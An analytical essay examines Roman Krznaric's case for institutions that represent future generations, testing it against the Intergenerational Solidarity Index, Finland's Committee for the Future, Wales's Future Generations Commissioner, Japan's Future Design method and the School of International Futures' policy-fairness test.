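# Popular advocacy for institutions that represent future generations: Roman Krznaric, the School of International Futures and the Long Now Foundation

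## The Good Ancestor's argument that democracy excludes future people

Institutions for future generations are public offices, committees or procedures that represent future people in government decisions. Finland and Wales have created some, and campaigners want many more. Philosophers have argued about these institutions for decades, but much of the advocacy comes from people who write for the general public. Roman Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* (2020) is a prominent example of this popular advocacy.

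Krznaric studied democratic government as a political scientist for about ten years before he turned to writing popular books, and he now describes himself as a public philosopher. The title of *The Good Ancestor* comes from Jonas Salk, who developed the first safe polio vaccine and left it unpatented. Salk asked whether people alive now were being good ancestors, and Krznaric builds the book around that question. He criticizes short-termism, which means giving too little weight to effects that arrive after the next election, financial quarter or news cycle. He proposes replacing it with long-term thinking, the habit of planning far ahead.

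In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, where he is a research fellow, Krznaric describes a tug of war between six drivers of short-termism and six ways to think long. The drivers are digital distraction; the clock, which has divided time ever more finely since the Middle Ages; speculative capitalism and electoral cycles, which both reward quick results; global networks, which make even the near future hard to predict; and the pursuit of endless growth, which pushes the planet past its limits. The ways to think long are deep-time humility, which means seeing human history as an eyeblink in the life of the Earth; a legacy mindset, which means wanting strangers in the future to remember us well; intergenerational justice; "cathedral thinking", which means starting projects that will outlast their founders; holistic forecasting, which maps several possible paths for civilisation; and a transcendent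 goal, which he defines as living within the means of one planet.

Krznaric sets a hundred years as the minimum for long-term thinking. He observes that businesses rarely look beyond a decade, whereas a century is about the length of a long human life, so anyone who plans that far must picture a world they can influence but will not see. He bases the threshold on psychology, not on any estimate of how far ahead consequences can be predicted. It has a drawback, because the interests of people living more than a century from now are harder to imagine than those of our own children, as Setälä (2024) points out in *The Politics of Non-Existence*.

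### The argument and its premises

Krznaric puts the political case most compactly in Resilience's *Four Ways to Redesign Democracy for Future Generations* (2020), an article that appeared with the book. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions taken now gravely affect people who are not yet born.
2. Those people have no vote, no rights and, in the vast majority of countries, no public body to speak for them.
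3. Their exclusion is of the same kind as the past exclusion of women and slaves.
4. Electing better politicians will not correct it, because short-termism is built into representative government.
5. Democracies therefore need new institutions, and Krznaric proposes guardians, citizens' assemblies, legal rights and stronger cities.

Hardly anyone disputes that present decisions have effects far into the future. Krznaric's examples are climate policy, the regulation of artificial intelligence and preparation for pandemics, and nuclear waste is another. He also accurately describes who lacks a vote. His comparison of future people with women and slaves is weaker, as is his claim about elections.

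Other writers share Krznaric's view that elections encourage short-term thinking. Setälä lists electoral competition, regular changes of government and organised interest groups among the features that shorten a democracy's time horizon. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, in a report for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, describe a short-term bias in many political systems. But a bias is only a tendency, and voters can still care about their great-grandchildren. Krznaric needs the stronger claim that such voters could never be numerous or steady enough to matter, which he asserts more than he argues for.

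### Can people who do not exist be disenfranchised?

To disenfranchise people ordinarily means to withhold a vote they could otherwise cast. British women could have voted in any election before 1918 if Parliament had let them, but no law could let someone who will be born in 2150 vote today. Krznaric sees part of this difficulty. He writes that the unborn cannot throw themselves in front of the King's horse like a suffragette or block a bridge in Alabama like a civil rights protester, and he takes this to show how powerless they are. It also shows where the comparison fails. Women and enslaved people could contradict the husbands and masters who claimed to speak for them, and they eventually won the right to speak for themselves, whereas future generations can only ever gain more proxies.

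Some critics, such as Könczöl (2013) in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, go further and hold that future persons have no actual rights or interests, so a representative would have nothing to represent. The political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy answers this objection in *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. People born in 2150 have no rights today, but they will have them then, and those later rights already give us duties. If a waste store leaks that year and poisons someone because engineers were careless, it matters little that the victim did not exist when they did the work.

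González-Ricoy finds the non-identity problem more worrying. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a different energy policy will have produced different people. Someone living in a hotter world cannot then complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers believe the problem can be overcome, and he sketches one solution, which is to assign the rights to future persons as a type (whoever turns out to be living then) rather than to particular individuals. On that view, a government wrongs the people of 2150 if it leaves them without a livable climate.

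If these arguments hold, Krznaric can answer the objection that there is nobody to be wronged, but he has not yet shown that future people are disenfranchised. A right to a livable climate is a claim of justice, and a government could fully honour it without anyone representing the unborn. Justice is usually connected to democracy through the all-affected principle, under which decisions should take account of the interests of everyone they significantly affect. Setälä is cautious about relying on this principle because it is a principle of justice, whereas democracy concerns self-government. She adds that it seems to make the weight of each person's interests depend on how much they have at stake, which is hard to reconcile with political equality.

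A more promising reply comes from within democratic theory. *Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* treats taking turns at governing as a key dimension of democracy. Whoever governs now accepts in principle that others will govern later, including people not yet born. This better explains what the unborn can lose. They have no vote to lose in an election held before their birth, but a present majority can eliminate options they would later have voted on, by letting a species die out or an ice sheet melt. This charge is narrower than Krznaric's and much easier to defend, because it applies to irreversible decisions and not to most ordinary policy.

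Future people can neither appoint nor dismiss a representative, so it is unclear who could speak for them. The Blog of the APA article lists three suggestions from recent political theory. Someone may count as a representative because the relevant audience, such as a court, accepts them in that role; because they share interests with the people they represent, as today's young may with the next generation; or because their independence and expertise lead them to act as those people would. Campos (2020) rejects the idea of representing future persons, but thinks politics can still consider their interests by representing children, who already belong partly to the future. Könczöl would base institutions on the psychological fact that people alive now care about those who come later.

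None of these proposals provides anyone who can say that the representative got it wrong. González-Ricoy cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that officials who speak for people unable to contradict them may use the role to pursue their own agendas. Setälä calls this danger misrepresentation and distinguishes it from negligence, where everyone understands the future interest well enough but ignores it. Open deliberation among varied people can help with misrepresentation, but she doubts that it does as much about negligence, which is a failure of motivation and Krznaric's main complaint.

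The comparison with women and slaves is a reminder that earlier electorates also thought their limits on who could vote were natural. But the argument should rest on a plainer premise, that democracies make irreversible decisions for people who will have rights and who cannot object in time. That is reason enough to look for new institutions, though it does not show which kind would help.

Krznaric also says that we have "colonised the future", especially in wealthy countries, by treating it as a dumping ground for ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste, as though nobody lived there. This is a more serious accusation than disenfranchisement, because leaving people out of a decision may be an oversight, while a coloniser takes something from them and profits from it. If the accusation holds, present people owe future people restraint and perhaps compensation, as well as a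 hearing.

Unlike future people, colonised peoples existed, lost land that they already held and fought back. Generations also pass on benefits. Krznaric himself lists the sown fields, cities and medical discoveries that earlier generations handed down, whereas colonies received their railways on less generous terms. The best defence of the metaphor is that benefits of one kind do not justify injuries of another. A generation that leaves vaccines to its successors has no right to leave them leaking waste as well. Read in that way, the metaphor describes burdens that one group shifts onto another without its consent while enjoying the benefits. Burning fossil fuel fits that description well. Public debt that pays for a railway fits it badly, since the people who repay the debt also ride the trains. The metaphor adds moral weight in the cases that fit, but it provides no way to identify them.

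### Do autocracies plan better?

In openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, Krznaric argues that even if elections cause short-termism, the remedy is not fewer elections. He quotes the scientist James Lovelock, who suggested in 2010 that democracy might have to go "on hold for a while", and the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who wrote that only an enlightened despot could push through the measures this century needs. Supporters of enlightened despotism point to China's investment in renewable energy and Singapore's public housing. Krznaric replies that they pick the best policies of two countries and ignore Saudi Arabia, Russia and Cambodia.

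To measure the problem rather than rely on anecdotes, Krznaric used the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, created by the interdisciplinary scientist Jamie McQuilkin. McQuilkin's 2018 version scored 120 countries on nine indicators, and the revised version in Krznaric's book scores 122 countries on ten. According to *About the Index* on Krznaric's website, McQuilkin wants to capture "investments or sacrifices" meant to increase or sustain the wellbeing of future generations. Two of the indicators, primary school staffing and child mortality, concern children who are already alive, so the index is not limited to the unborn.

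McQuilkin converts each indicator to a score between 1 and 100. He then takes the arithmetic mean of the three scores within each of three dimensions (environmental, economic and social) and combines the results using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product). A geometric mean is lower when the dimensions are uneven, so a country cannot fully make up for a poor environmental score with a high savings rate. Finally, he applies a multiplier, based on the tenth indicator, that lowers the score of countries that produce a lot of fossil fuel per person.

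Iceland, which ranks first, is an example. The raw figures below come from the *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* on Roman Krznaric's website, and the scores follow if each scale is linear between its end points.

| Dimension | Indicator | Scale, from 1 to 100 | Iceland | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Yearly change in forest cover | no net loss scores 100 | +2.72% | 100 |
| | GDP per global hectare of carbon footprint | $0 to $25,000 | $17,800 | 71 |
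| | Renewable and nuclear share of energy | 0% to 100% | 83.1% | 83 |
| Economic | Inequality of wealth (Gini coefficient) | 90 to 60 | 73.1 | 57 |
| | Current account balance, share of GDP | −10% to 0% | +4.67% | 100 |
| | Adjusted net savings, share of national income | 0% to 20% | 12.9% | 65 |
| Social | Pupils per primary teacher | 50 to 10 | 10 | 100 |
| | Child mortality against the level expected for its income | 50% above to 50% below | 2.18 per 1,000 | 100 |
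| | Predicted births per woman, adjusted for child mortality | 1.05 or 4.2, to 1.8 | 1.82 | 99 |

Iceland's environmental scores average about 85, its economic scores 74 and its social scores almost 100. Their geometric mean is between 85 and 86. Iceland produces no fossil fuel, so the penalty does not apply, and its published score is 85.7.

Krznaric and McQuilkin compare the scores with a standard measure of liberal democracy from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg whose experts rate countries on elections, civil liberties and checks on government. Democracies made up 21 of the 25 countries with the highest solidarity scores, and autocracies made up 21 of the 25 with the lowest. The 60 democracies averaged 60 points and the 62 autocracies 42. China came 25th and Singapore 41st. More decentralised countries also tended to score higher, which Krznaric uses to support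 giving cities more power. He adds on his website that China and Vietnam, which score well for autocracies, are much less centralised than Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

These figures seriously weaken the claim that autocracies as a group look further ahead, but they cannot show that democracy causes the difference. Rich and stable countries tend to be democratic and can also afford teachers, savings and wind farms. According to the same web page, wealth may explain both stability and solidarity. In the 2018 version, income per head alone accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in scores. A good outcome also doesn't show that a government planned for it. Iceland's clean energy, for example, owes a great deal to its volcanoes and rivers.

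The ranking also depends heavily on choices that McQuilkin had to make. Norway led the 2018 version with 78 points but came 26th in the revision, mainly because of the new penalty on oil and gas. On the other nine indicators alone, it would score in the low or middle eighties, close to Iceland. Iceland rose from last among the Nordic countries to first in the world, partly because the earlier data still reflected Iceland's financial crisis and partly because McQuilkin changed the averaging formula. A country with eight perfect scores and one score of 1 would get 60 points under the old formula and about 87 under the new one.

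Fertility is the most contestable indicator. McQuilkin gives full marks for 1.8 births per woman, slightly below the rate that keeps a population stable, reasoning that a slow decline eases pressure on the environment and leaves more resources for each person. *About the Index* acknowledges that ideal birth rates are much debated. Someone who fears ageing and shrinking populations would choose another number. Without this indicator, South Korea would score about 73 instead of 66, and Singapore, one of the two countries on which the argument about autocracy depends, about 69 instead of 63. Other countries' scores would also change, so these figures alone do not show the two countries' new ranks. Any country with 4.2 or more births per woman gets the lowest mark for fertility, whatever its government plans. This lowers the scores of Burundi and Cameroon, both poor autocracies, and widens the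 gap between democracies and autocracies.

The available edition of the index has not changed since the book came out. The data page on Roman Krznaric's website still labels it "Index 2019", although the page describes the index as under active development.

Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) took up the question with better methods in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* Inspired by McQuilkin, they used data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. They measured "long-term benevolence" by combining six V-Dem ratings: equality in education, equality in health, spending on public goods rather than favours to particular groups, and three ratings of how seriously political leaders reason in public. After controlling for geography, religion, legal origins and population density, they found that democracies scored higher in every decade, by at least 0.85 of a standard deviation.

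They also examined the spread of scores, because averages cannot test Rees's call for an enlightened despot. If some autocrats governed unusually well and others unusually badly, autocracies should cluster at both ends of the scale. Growth rates show this pattern, but long-term benevolence does not. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies reaches any given level of benevolence. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty best performers of the 2010s.

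This study also has limits. Half of its measure rates something close to democracy itself, because leaders who must face voters and a free press have reasons to justify themselves in public. The same project also supplied both the ratings and the classification of regimes. Millemaci and colleagues report that most of their results hold with a smaller set of indicators. They also tried to separate cause from correlation by using historical influences on democracy, such as a country's suitability for irrigation, but they admit that critics could question the assumptions involved. Still, two measures built in different ways point in the same direction. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* suggests one reason: autocracies that care about the climate may produce policies efficiently, but they often struggle more than democracies to learn whether local officials enforce them.

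Krznaric's answer to the admirers of autocracy therefore holds up fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with his own claim that short-termism lies too deep in representative government for elections to correct. He and McQuilkin split the index at its midpoint and classed 75 per cent of democracies as long-term, most of which lacked the institutions he recommends. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Intergenerational Solidarity Index* (2022) draws the more natural conclusion that short-termism is not inherent to democracy. Krznaric can reasonably reply that a high score means only that a country does better than others, and that even Sweden could do more. But this weakens his claim from saying that elections cannot correct short-termism to saying that democracies could do better, so the case for new institutions depends on whether they improve anything. One discouraging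 result from the 2018 version of the index is that countries whose constitutions mention future generations scored no better, on average, than other countries.

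## Guardians, citizens' assemblies and the record so far

Krznaric calls the system he wants "deep democracy", and it has four parts. Guardians of the future are public officials or bodies that represent future generations, and Krznaric wants them to speak for today's children too. Citizens' assemblies keep the guardians in check. A lottery picks assembly members from everyone aged 12 and over, and they hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Krznaric would also give the assemblies defined powers of enforcement. Intergenerational rights give guardians and assemblies a legal standard to hold governments to. Finally, national governments pass much of their power to cities.

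Most of these parts make up for a weakness in another. A guardian may lose touch with the public, so ordinary people watch over it. Assembly members go home when their work is done, so a permanent office has to follow up. A government could still ignore them all, which is one reason to want rights that courts can enforce. Giving power to cities fits less well with the rest. It answers a different complaint, that corporations and other vested interests capture central government, and it would leave a national guardian with less to oversee.

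Courts have recognised some rights of this kind. In 1993 the lawyer Antonio Oposa, acting for 43 children, persuaded the Supreme Court of the Philippines that they could sue over logging licences on behalf of later generations as well as their own. The ruling let the case proceed but did not cancel any licences. In his article for Resilience, Krznaric concedes that enforcement is a problem, since governments that fail to protect the rights of living people can hardly be trusted to protect those of the unborn. His evidence for cities comes partly from the Intergenerational Solidarity Index and partly from examples such as the 279 American mayors who pledged to uphold the Paris climate agreement in 2017, after President Trump announced that the United States would leave it. But pledges are easy to make, and a city that cuts its own emissions is still affected by emissions from elsewhere.

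### Finland's committee and the Welsh commissioner

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, after a recession and the collapse of the neighbouring Soviet Union. It has 17 members of parliament, from all parties in proportion to their seats. About every four years the government publishes a report on a long-term question, and the committee writes parliament's reply. The committee also chooses its own subjects to study, often new technologies. It became permanent in 2000, although successive governments had resisted the idea. Anderson, in *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, cites a former vice-chair's complaints that it had a staff of three, no role in scrutinising bills and little appeal for ambitious politicians.

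Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, nevertheless credit the committee with substantial influence. It has put subjects on parliament's agenda, and governments have tended to adopt its replies. Adoption is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because members of the governing parties sit on the committee and are unlikely to write replies that their own ministers would reject. Jones and colleagues suggest that the committee has lasted partly because it has too little power to provoke a serious challenge. Anderson wonders whether the committee also depends on Finland's habit of coalition government, and whether bodies that need agreement between all parties can take on the most divisive questions.

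The British government abolished the United Kingdom's Sustainable Development Commission in 2010. Davies, who had been its commissioner for Wales, writes in *Future Generations Commissioners* (2017) that the abolition strengthened the Welsh minister Jane Davidson's resolve to put a similar post into law. Wales wanted an office that a minister could not easily close, and the result was the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015.

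Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that the Act applies to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards. These bodies must set and publish objectives that serve seven national goals, among them a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language. They must also try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years to act as a guardian of that ability. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her.

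The commissioner can advise, publish research and criticise, but can compel very little. The strongest tool is a "section 20 review", an investigation in which a public body must take part, supply evidence and respond to recommendations. Under the Act, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, but it may decline for a good reason or choose another course. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the recommendations as binding. The commissioner cannot veto a law, stop a project or fine anyone. Walker, for example, has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales but has no power to impose one.

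Howe carried out two section 20 reviews, one of public procurement and one of the Welsh Government's own methods. She has said that the threat of a review alone sometimes led to action. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) adds a third, named Project Ynni after the Welsh word for energy.

### A road cancelled and reconsidered

In Farsight's *Representing Unborn Generations*, an interview from the end of her term, Howe singled out her opposition to the M4 relief road, a new stretch of motorway that the Welsh Government wanted to build near Newport to reduce congestion. She objected that it would use up the government's entire borrowing capacity, and she asked ministers to explain how the plan complied with the Act. By her account, they could not. Business groups responded with models of the economic benefits, which she disputed, arguing that a new motorway was the wrong solution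 for this century and did not fit the national goals.

In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road. Howe says that some of the money then went to public transport, and that a moratorium on more than 50 infrastructure projects followed. Her questions may well have made the plan harder to defend, but Drakeford had other reasons to drop it. Black (2026), a Liberal Democrat councillor, cites cost and the environment in the blog post *A U-turn too far*. A government worried about its budget might have made the same decision without a commissioner.

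The decision has also proved easy to reopen, which shows that a guardian with only advisory powers can persuade one government and then have to persuade the next. Labour lost power in Wales in 2026, and in October the new Plaid Cymru government announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived*, 2026). It has ruled out the original route, but the options could include a new motorway, according to a BBC report (quoted in Ames, *In search of the least best solution*, 2026). Before the announcement, Walker had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). Two weeks later Labour, which had scrapped the road when it was in government, proposed a motion calling for work on a new one (Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4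 relief road*, 2026).

### The official verdict on the Welsh Act

In March 2026 the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published *Fit for the Future?*, the latest official review of the Act. The review draws on evidence from public bodies, campaigners and academics, and on discussions with nearly 350 members of the public. The committee found "pockets of good practice" but concluded that progress had been too slow. Most of the public participants knew little about the Act. They liked its aims once someone explained them, but many felt that officials ignored their views.

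Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals. In 2025, Audit Wales had published a similar finding by the Auditor General that the Act was not driving the "system-wide change" its makers intended. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned the committee of "future-generations washing", in which public bodies adopt the Act's vocabulary without changing what they do.

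Most of the more encouraging figures come from the commissioners. Howe says that 64 per cent of her recommendations appeared in party manifestos in 2021 and 59 per cent in the government's programme, though some of those parties may already have agreed with her. Future Generations Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 of Wales's Public Services Boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local services, are working on climate risk assessments. Only half were doing so before Walker's 2025 report. This is a clearer change, although an assessment does not by itself protect people from flooding. Several witnesses, including Howe, told the committee that it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision.

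Many witnesses said that the Act "lacks teeth", while others feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges when a public body's decision goes against the Act. It also wants the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner in the long run, because a guardian whose budget depends on ministers may hesitate to criticise them. Funding already matters because Section 20 reviews are expensive and new accounting rules prevent Walker from saving up for them.

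The history of stronger guardians helps explain the committee's caution. The table below draws mainly on Jones and colleagues and adds the committee's proposal for Wales.

| Guardian | Period | Strongest powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Reports to parliament | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's commission | 2001 to 2006 | Could hold up bills | Ended after a single term |
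| Hungary's commissioner | 2008 to 2012 | Investigated complaints and went to court | Lost most powers and much of its budget |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | Reviews and recommendations | Senedd committee wants power to start legal challenges |

These four cases don't establish that guardians survive only if they are weak, because they are few and differed in other ways. Hungary's commissioner pursued more than 200 substantive cases a year and surely made enemies, but the post lost its independence when a newly elected government rewrote the whole constitution and merged four commissioners into one. A weaker office might not have survived that either. The pattern does suggest that a guardian needs legal protection and steady support from several parties before it gets powers that could seriously frustrate a government.

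### The campaign for a British commissioner

Krznaric thought that the Welsh model should be adopted more widely and given more power. In 2020 he supported Today for Tomorrow, a campaign for a commissioner for the whole United Kingdom who could hold public bodies legally to account. Lord Bird, who co-founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, introduced the plan in the House of Lords as a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. An informal group of MPs and peers, which Jones had helped to set up, supported the bill's development. Krznaric wrote that the campaign was winning a surprising amount of cross-party support. But like most bills introduced without government backing, the bill never became law, and the United Kingdom still has no such commissioner.

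Campaigners have since turned towards the Finnish model. Walker reports in *A Senedd that works for Future Generations* that a coalition of more than twenty organisations is now asking for a cross-party group and a parliamentary Committee for the Future. Walker wants the same kind of committee in Wales, because the Act binds public bodies but does not apply to the Senedd. A committee would be easier to create than a commissioner with legal powers, since parliaments can set up committees under their existing procedures. But it would be less independent, because its members would still belong to parties and face elections.

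### Citizens' assemblies and Future Design

Krznaric trusts ordinary citizens more than politicians. He cites the political scientist Graham Smith, who finds that citizens' assemblies do better than conventional democratic bodies at getting participants to consider distant consequences. Krznaric attributes this to the time assemblies allow for slow thinking and to random selection, which brings in varied people and makes it harder for the usual elites to dominate. Members also have no seats to defend, so they don't face the electoral pressure that he blames for much short-termism.

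The citizens' assembly that Ireland's parliament established in 2016 helped to bring about a referendum on abortion, which shows that politicians will sometimes act on an assembly's recommendations. But it is weak evidence of how they would respond to recommendations about the distant future, since abortion law mainly concerns people alive now. Smith's comparison is also limited, because it is about what participants consider, and people can give serious thought to the year 2100 and still vote for lower taxes.

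The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo founded Future Design to make the distant future feel more real. *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* (Krznaric, 2020) explains the method. A town invites residents to meetings, where they first discuss local plans from a present-day perspective. They then put on yellow ceremonial robes and work on the plans again, imagining that they are living in the town in 2060 at their current age.

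In early sessions, organisers assigned some residents to speak for the present and others, wearing the robes, to speak for 2060. Krznaric says in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, an interview with Henderson, that the second group tended to make much more radical proposals on subjects such as health care and the environment. But debates between the two groups grew tense, so organisers moved to a single group whose members take both viewpoints in turn, and sometimes a viewpoint from the past as well. Krznaric reports similar results from both versions.

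Using a single group probably makes for better meetings but weaker evidence. Researchers with two groups can compare people who imagined 2060 with people who did not. In a single group, everybody has already discussed the subject once before putting on the robes, so they might change their minds because of the extra discussion or because they want to play the part well. The older version has a different weakness, because a resident of 2060 enjoys a new water main that other people paid for decades earlier, and so naturally favours ambitious plans. A harder test is whether people still want the water main after they take off the robes and have to pay for it.

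Saijo and three colleagues tested a choice of this kind in a laboratory experiment, *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three people chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the next group. In ordinary groups, 28 per cent chose the option that favoured their successors. When one member had to speak for later groups, 60 per cent did. The effect is large, and the ordinary groups provide a proper comparison. But a single spokesperson is more like a guardian than a group of residents wearing robes. A short game with modest stakes also cannot show whether people would make the same choice months later about their own water bills.

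The small town of Yahaba, which began using Future Design in 2015, provides some evidence from real policy. Its water system was decaying, and discussions about long-term investment led to an agreement to raise water rates by 6 per cent. This is more persuasive than a bold plan on paper because people accepted a cost to themselves. Still, it is hard to say how much the exercise contributed, since there was no similar town that discussed its water system without Future Design. Old pipes also cause problems long before 2060, so residents might have agreed to pay for repairs anyway.

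Yahaba's mayor opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019 to use the method across local government, and cities such as Kyoto and Suita have taken it up, as has Japan's finance ministry. Krznaric says that participants' "discount rate" falls, meaning that they give more weight to benefits that arrive later. He gives no measurements of that rate, either before the exercise or a year after it, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

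### Authority and knowledge

People who are not yet born have not authorised any guardian to speak for them. Krznaric raises a version of this objection when he asks why teenage climate strikers should rely on "proxy adult representatives" instead of having their own say. He also asks how guardians can be made to deal with the full range of issues, including racial injustice that passes from one generation to the next. Governments can give teenagers a say by lowering the voting age, as Wales has done by letting people vote at 16, and Krznaric's assemblies would admit them at 12, but neither change gives a say to people who are not yet born.

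In *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (2021), Jörg Tremmel proposes adding a branch that represents future generations to the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. This suggests a reply to the objection. In many countries judges are not elected and get their authority from a constitution that living citizens accept, and a guardian's authority could come from the same place. The Welsh commissioner already has something like it, since an elected parliament created the post and can abolish it. Such authority makes someone a legitimate public official, but it does not show that the official speaks accurately for future people, and an assembly of living citizens cannot confirm that either.

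How much this matters depends on the guardian's powers. A commissioner who can only question ministers needs little more authority than an auditor. The Senedd committee's proposal is also fairly modest, because a commissioner who went to court would still have to persuade a judge. An official who could block an elected parliament's decisions would need a much stronger justification than Krznaric's assemblies or Tremmel's fourth branch can provide.

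Guardians also face the objection that nobody knows what future people will want. Howe accepts this. She told Farsight that her office didn't try to guess, so it asked people alive today what they thought was important for those who come later. Davies traces the seven goals to a national consultation called The Wales We Want. The consultation gives the goals democratic support, but it reflects what present people hope for future generations rather than what those generations will want. Future Design has the same limitation, since the residents in robes still have present-day tastes.

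People in 2100 will almost certainly want clean water and protection from floods, whatever else they value. It is far less certain that they will want another motorway around Newport, since that depends on how they travel and where they work. A guardian can therefore speak most confidently about basic needs and irreversible losses. The Welsh Act covers much more than these. For instance, many people in Wales want their descendants to have a thriving Welsh language, and a commissioner who promotes it is representing people alive today at least as much as anyone unborn.

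## Two organisations: SOIF's policy test and Long Now's cultural work

A guardian who objects to a motorway has to show that building it would be unfair to future generations. The School of International Futures (SOIF), a non-profit organisation in London, has written a test for this. Since 2012, SOIF has helped governments and other bodies use foresight, which means planning for several possible futures rather than relying on a single forecast.

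The test began in Portugal in 2018, when the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, a charitable foundation in Lisbon, set out to put fairness between generations on the country's political agenda. Through its research, the foundation found that politicians supported the idea but lacked information about the long-term effects of policies. They also had little incentive to look for it, because unborn people are not their constituents. The foundation commissioned SOIF to address both problems, according to SOIF's *Framework for Intergenerational Fairness Pilot Report* (2020).

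The School of International Futures' *Fair Public Policies for All Generations* had more than 400 contributors. Its acknowledgements thank Krznaric for his advice and list Jane Davidson, the minister behind the Welsh Act, as a member of the advisory board. The framework therefore comes from the same circle as the proposals for guardians, and praise from that circle is not independent evidence that the framework works.

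SOIF calls a policy fair if it lets people of all ages meet their needs, and if it meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The first condition covers everyone now alive, from schoolchildren to pensioners. The second comes from the 1987 Brundtland report, which popularised the phrase "sustainable development".

### Three parts, five questions

The framework has three parts. Under "institutional ownership", a network of independent bodies, universities and civil society groups commissions assessments and answers to the public for them. In a "national dialogue" lasting about twelve months, citizens and experts agree on a vision of the country at least a generation ahead. The policy assessment tool is a spreadsheet that assessors fill in for one policy at a time. SOIF considers all three parts essential but released the spreadsheet first, because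 an assessment takes hours or days while the institutions could take decades to establish.

Assessors ask whether the policy does any of the following:

1. disadvantages people at a particular stage of life;
2. disadvantages people living at a particular time, present or future;
3. makes inequality more likely to pass from one generation to the next;
4. restricts the choices of future generations;
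5. moves society away from its vision for the future.

Assessors work in five stages. In the first, a diagnostic that takes two to four hours, they decide how far ahead to look, describe what would happen without the policy, list the likely effects and give first answers to the five questions. If the policy is clearly fair or clearly unfair, they can stop there. Otherwise they study the main impacts more closely, using data, economic models or workshops. They then test their findings against four imagined futures for Portugal, which range from strong growth to a debt default and mass emigration. Next they examine how the government made the policy, including whether it consulted the people affected. Finally they write up their conclusions and recommendations, and an independent reviewer checks the work.

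### A pension reform put to the test

Three Portuguese institutions tried the tool between June and September 2020. Only the central bank, the Banco de Portugal, completed a full assessment. Its two assessors examined the 2007 pension reform, which tied new pensions to life expectancy, based them on a worker's whole career rather than its final years, changed the yearly increases and raised the penalty for early retirement. As the counterfactual, they assumed the government would have raised taxes to pay for pensions.

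The bank found that people who had already retired lost almost nothing, except that their yearly increases became less generous. Those who retired from 2008 onwards had contributed at the same rate as earlier pensioners but would work longer and receive less. But without the reform, the government expected the system to become unsustainable within ten years, and younger workers would have had to pay for it.

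SOIF's instructions to assessors are in the School of International Futures' *Framework for Intergenerational Fairness* (2021), and applying them to the bank's findings gives roughly these answers:

- **Stage of life:** yes. Workers close to retirement had little time to save more or change their plans. Assessors must answer yes if any age group suffers significantly, even when others gain.
- **Period in time:** yes. People retiring after 2007 do worse than those who retired before. The guide counts a sacrifice by one generation as a disadvantage even if later generations benefit from it.
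- **Inherited inequality:** unclear. Smaller pensions may force poorer families to support their parents, but higher contributions would have squeezed young workers.
- **Future choices:** probably not. A solvent pension system leaves later governments more room to act.
- **Vision:** mixed. SOIF's draft vision for Portugal speaks of "meeting the needs of both the young and the elderly", and the reform helps young workers at the expense of new pensioners.

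On this reading, the reform fails two of the tests outright. Under the guide, assessors can still call a policy fair when its benefits outweigh its unfairness, and the bank's team judged the reform "probably fair", with some key exceptions.

The verdict depends heavily on the counterfactual. The bank asked whether the reform was fairer than higher taxes. If it had compared the reform with one that also trimmed existing pensions, the lenient treatment of existing retirees might have looked like the main injustice. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the five questions do not specify which to use. Outside reviewers broadly agreed with the pilot assessments but questioned the strength of some counterfactuals, and SOIF revised the tool in response.

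The example also mostly concerns people who were already alive in 2007. It shows that the test can help officials think about how to share a burden between today's young and old, but it is much weaker evidence that the test can protect people born in 2150.

### Whose vision, and whose judgement?

No national dialogue had taken place when SOIF released the tool, so SOIF's staff drew on earlier Portuguese planning exercises to write an illustrative vision, with one statement for each of 27 subjects. Few people would object to its goals of clean water and affordable food, but its preference for a multilateral approach to international security is a political position. If a government chose to rely on one strong ally instead, the tool would rate that policy as unfair to future generations because it moved Portugal away from the vision, even though those generations might benefit from the alliance.

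A real dialogue would give the vision democratic authority, but like the consultation behind the Welsh goals, it would record only the wishes of people alive today. SOIF partly anticipates this by recommending a new dialogue at least twice a decade, run mostly by new people each time so that one generation does not control the process. The question about restricting future choices avoids the problem better than the others, because assessors can identify irreversible decisions without a vision.

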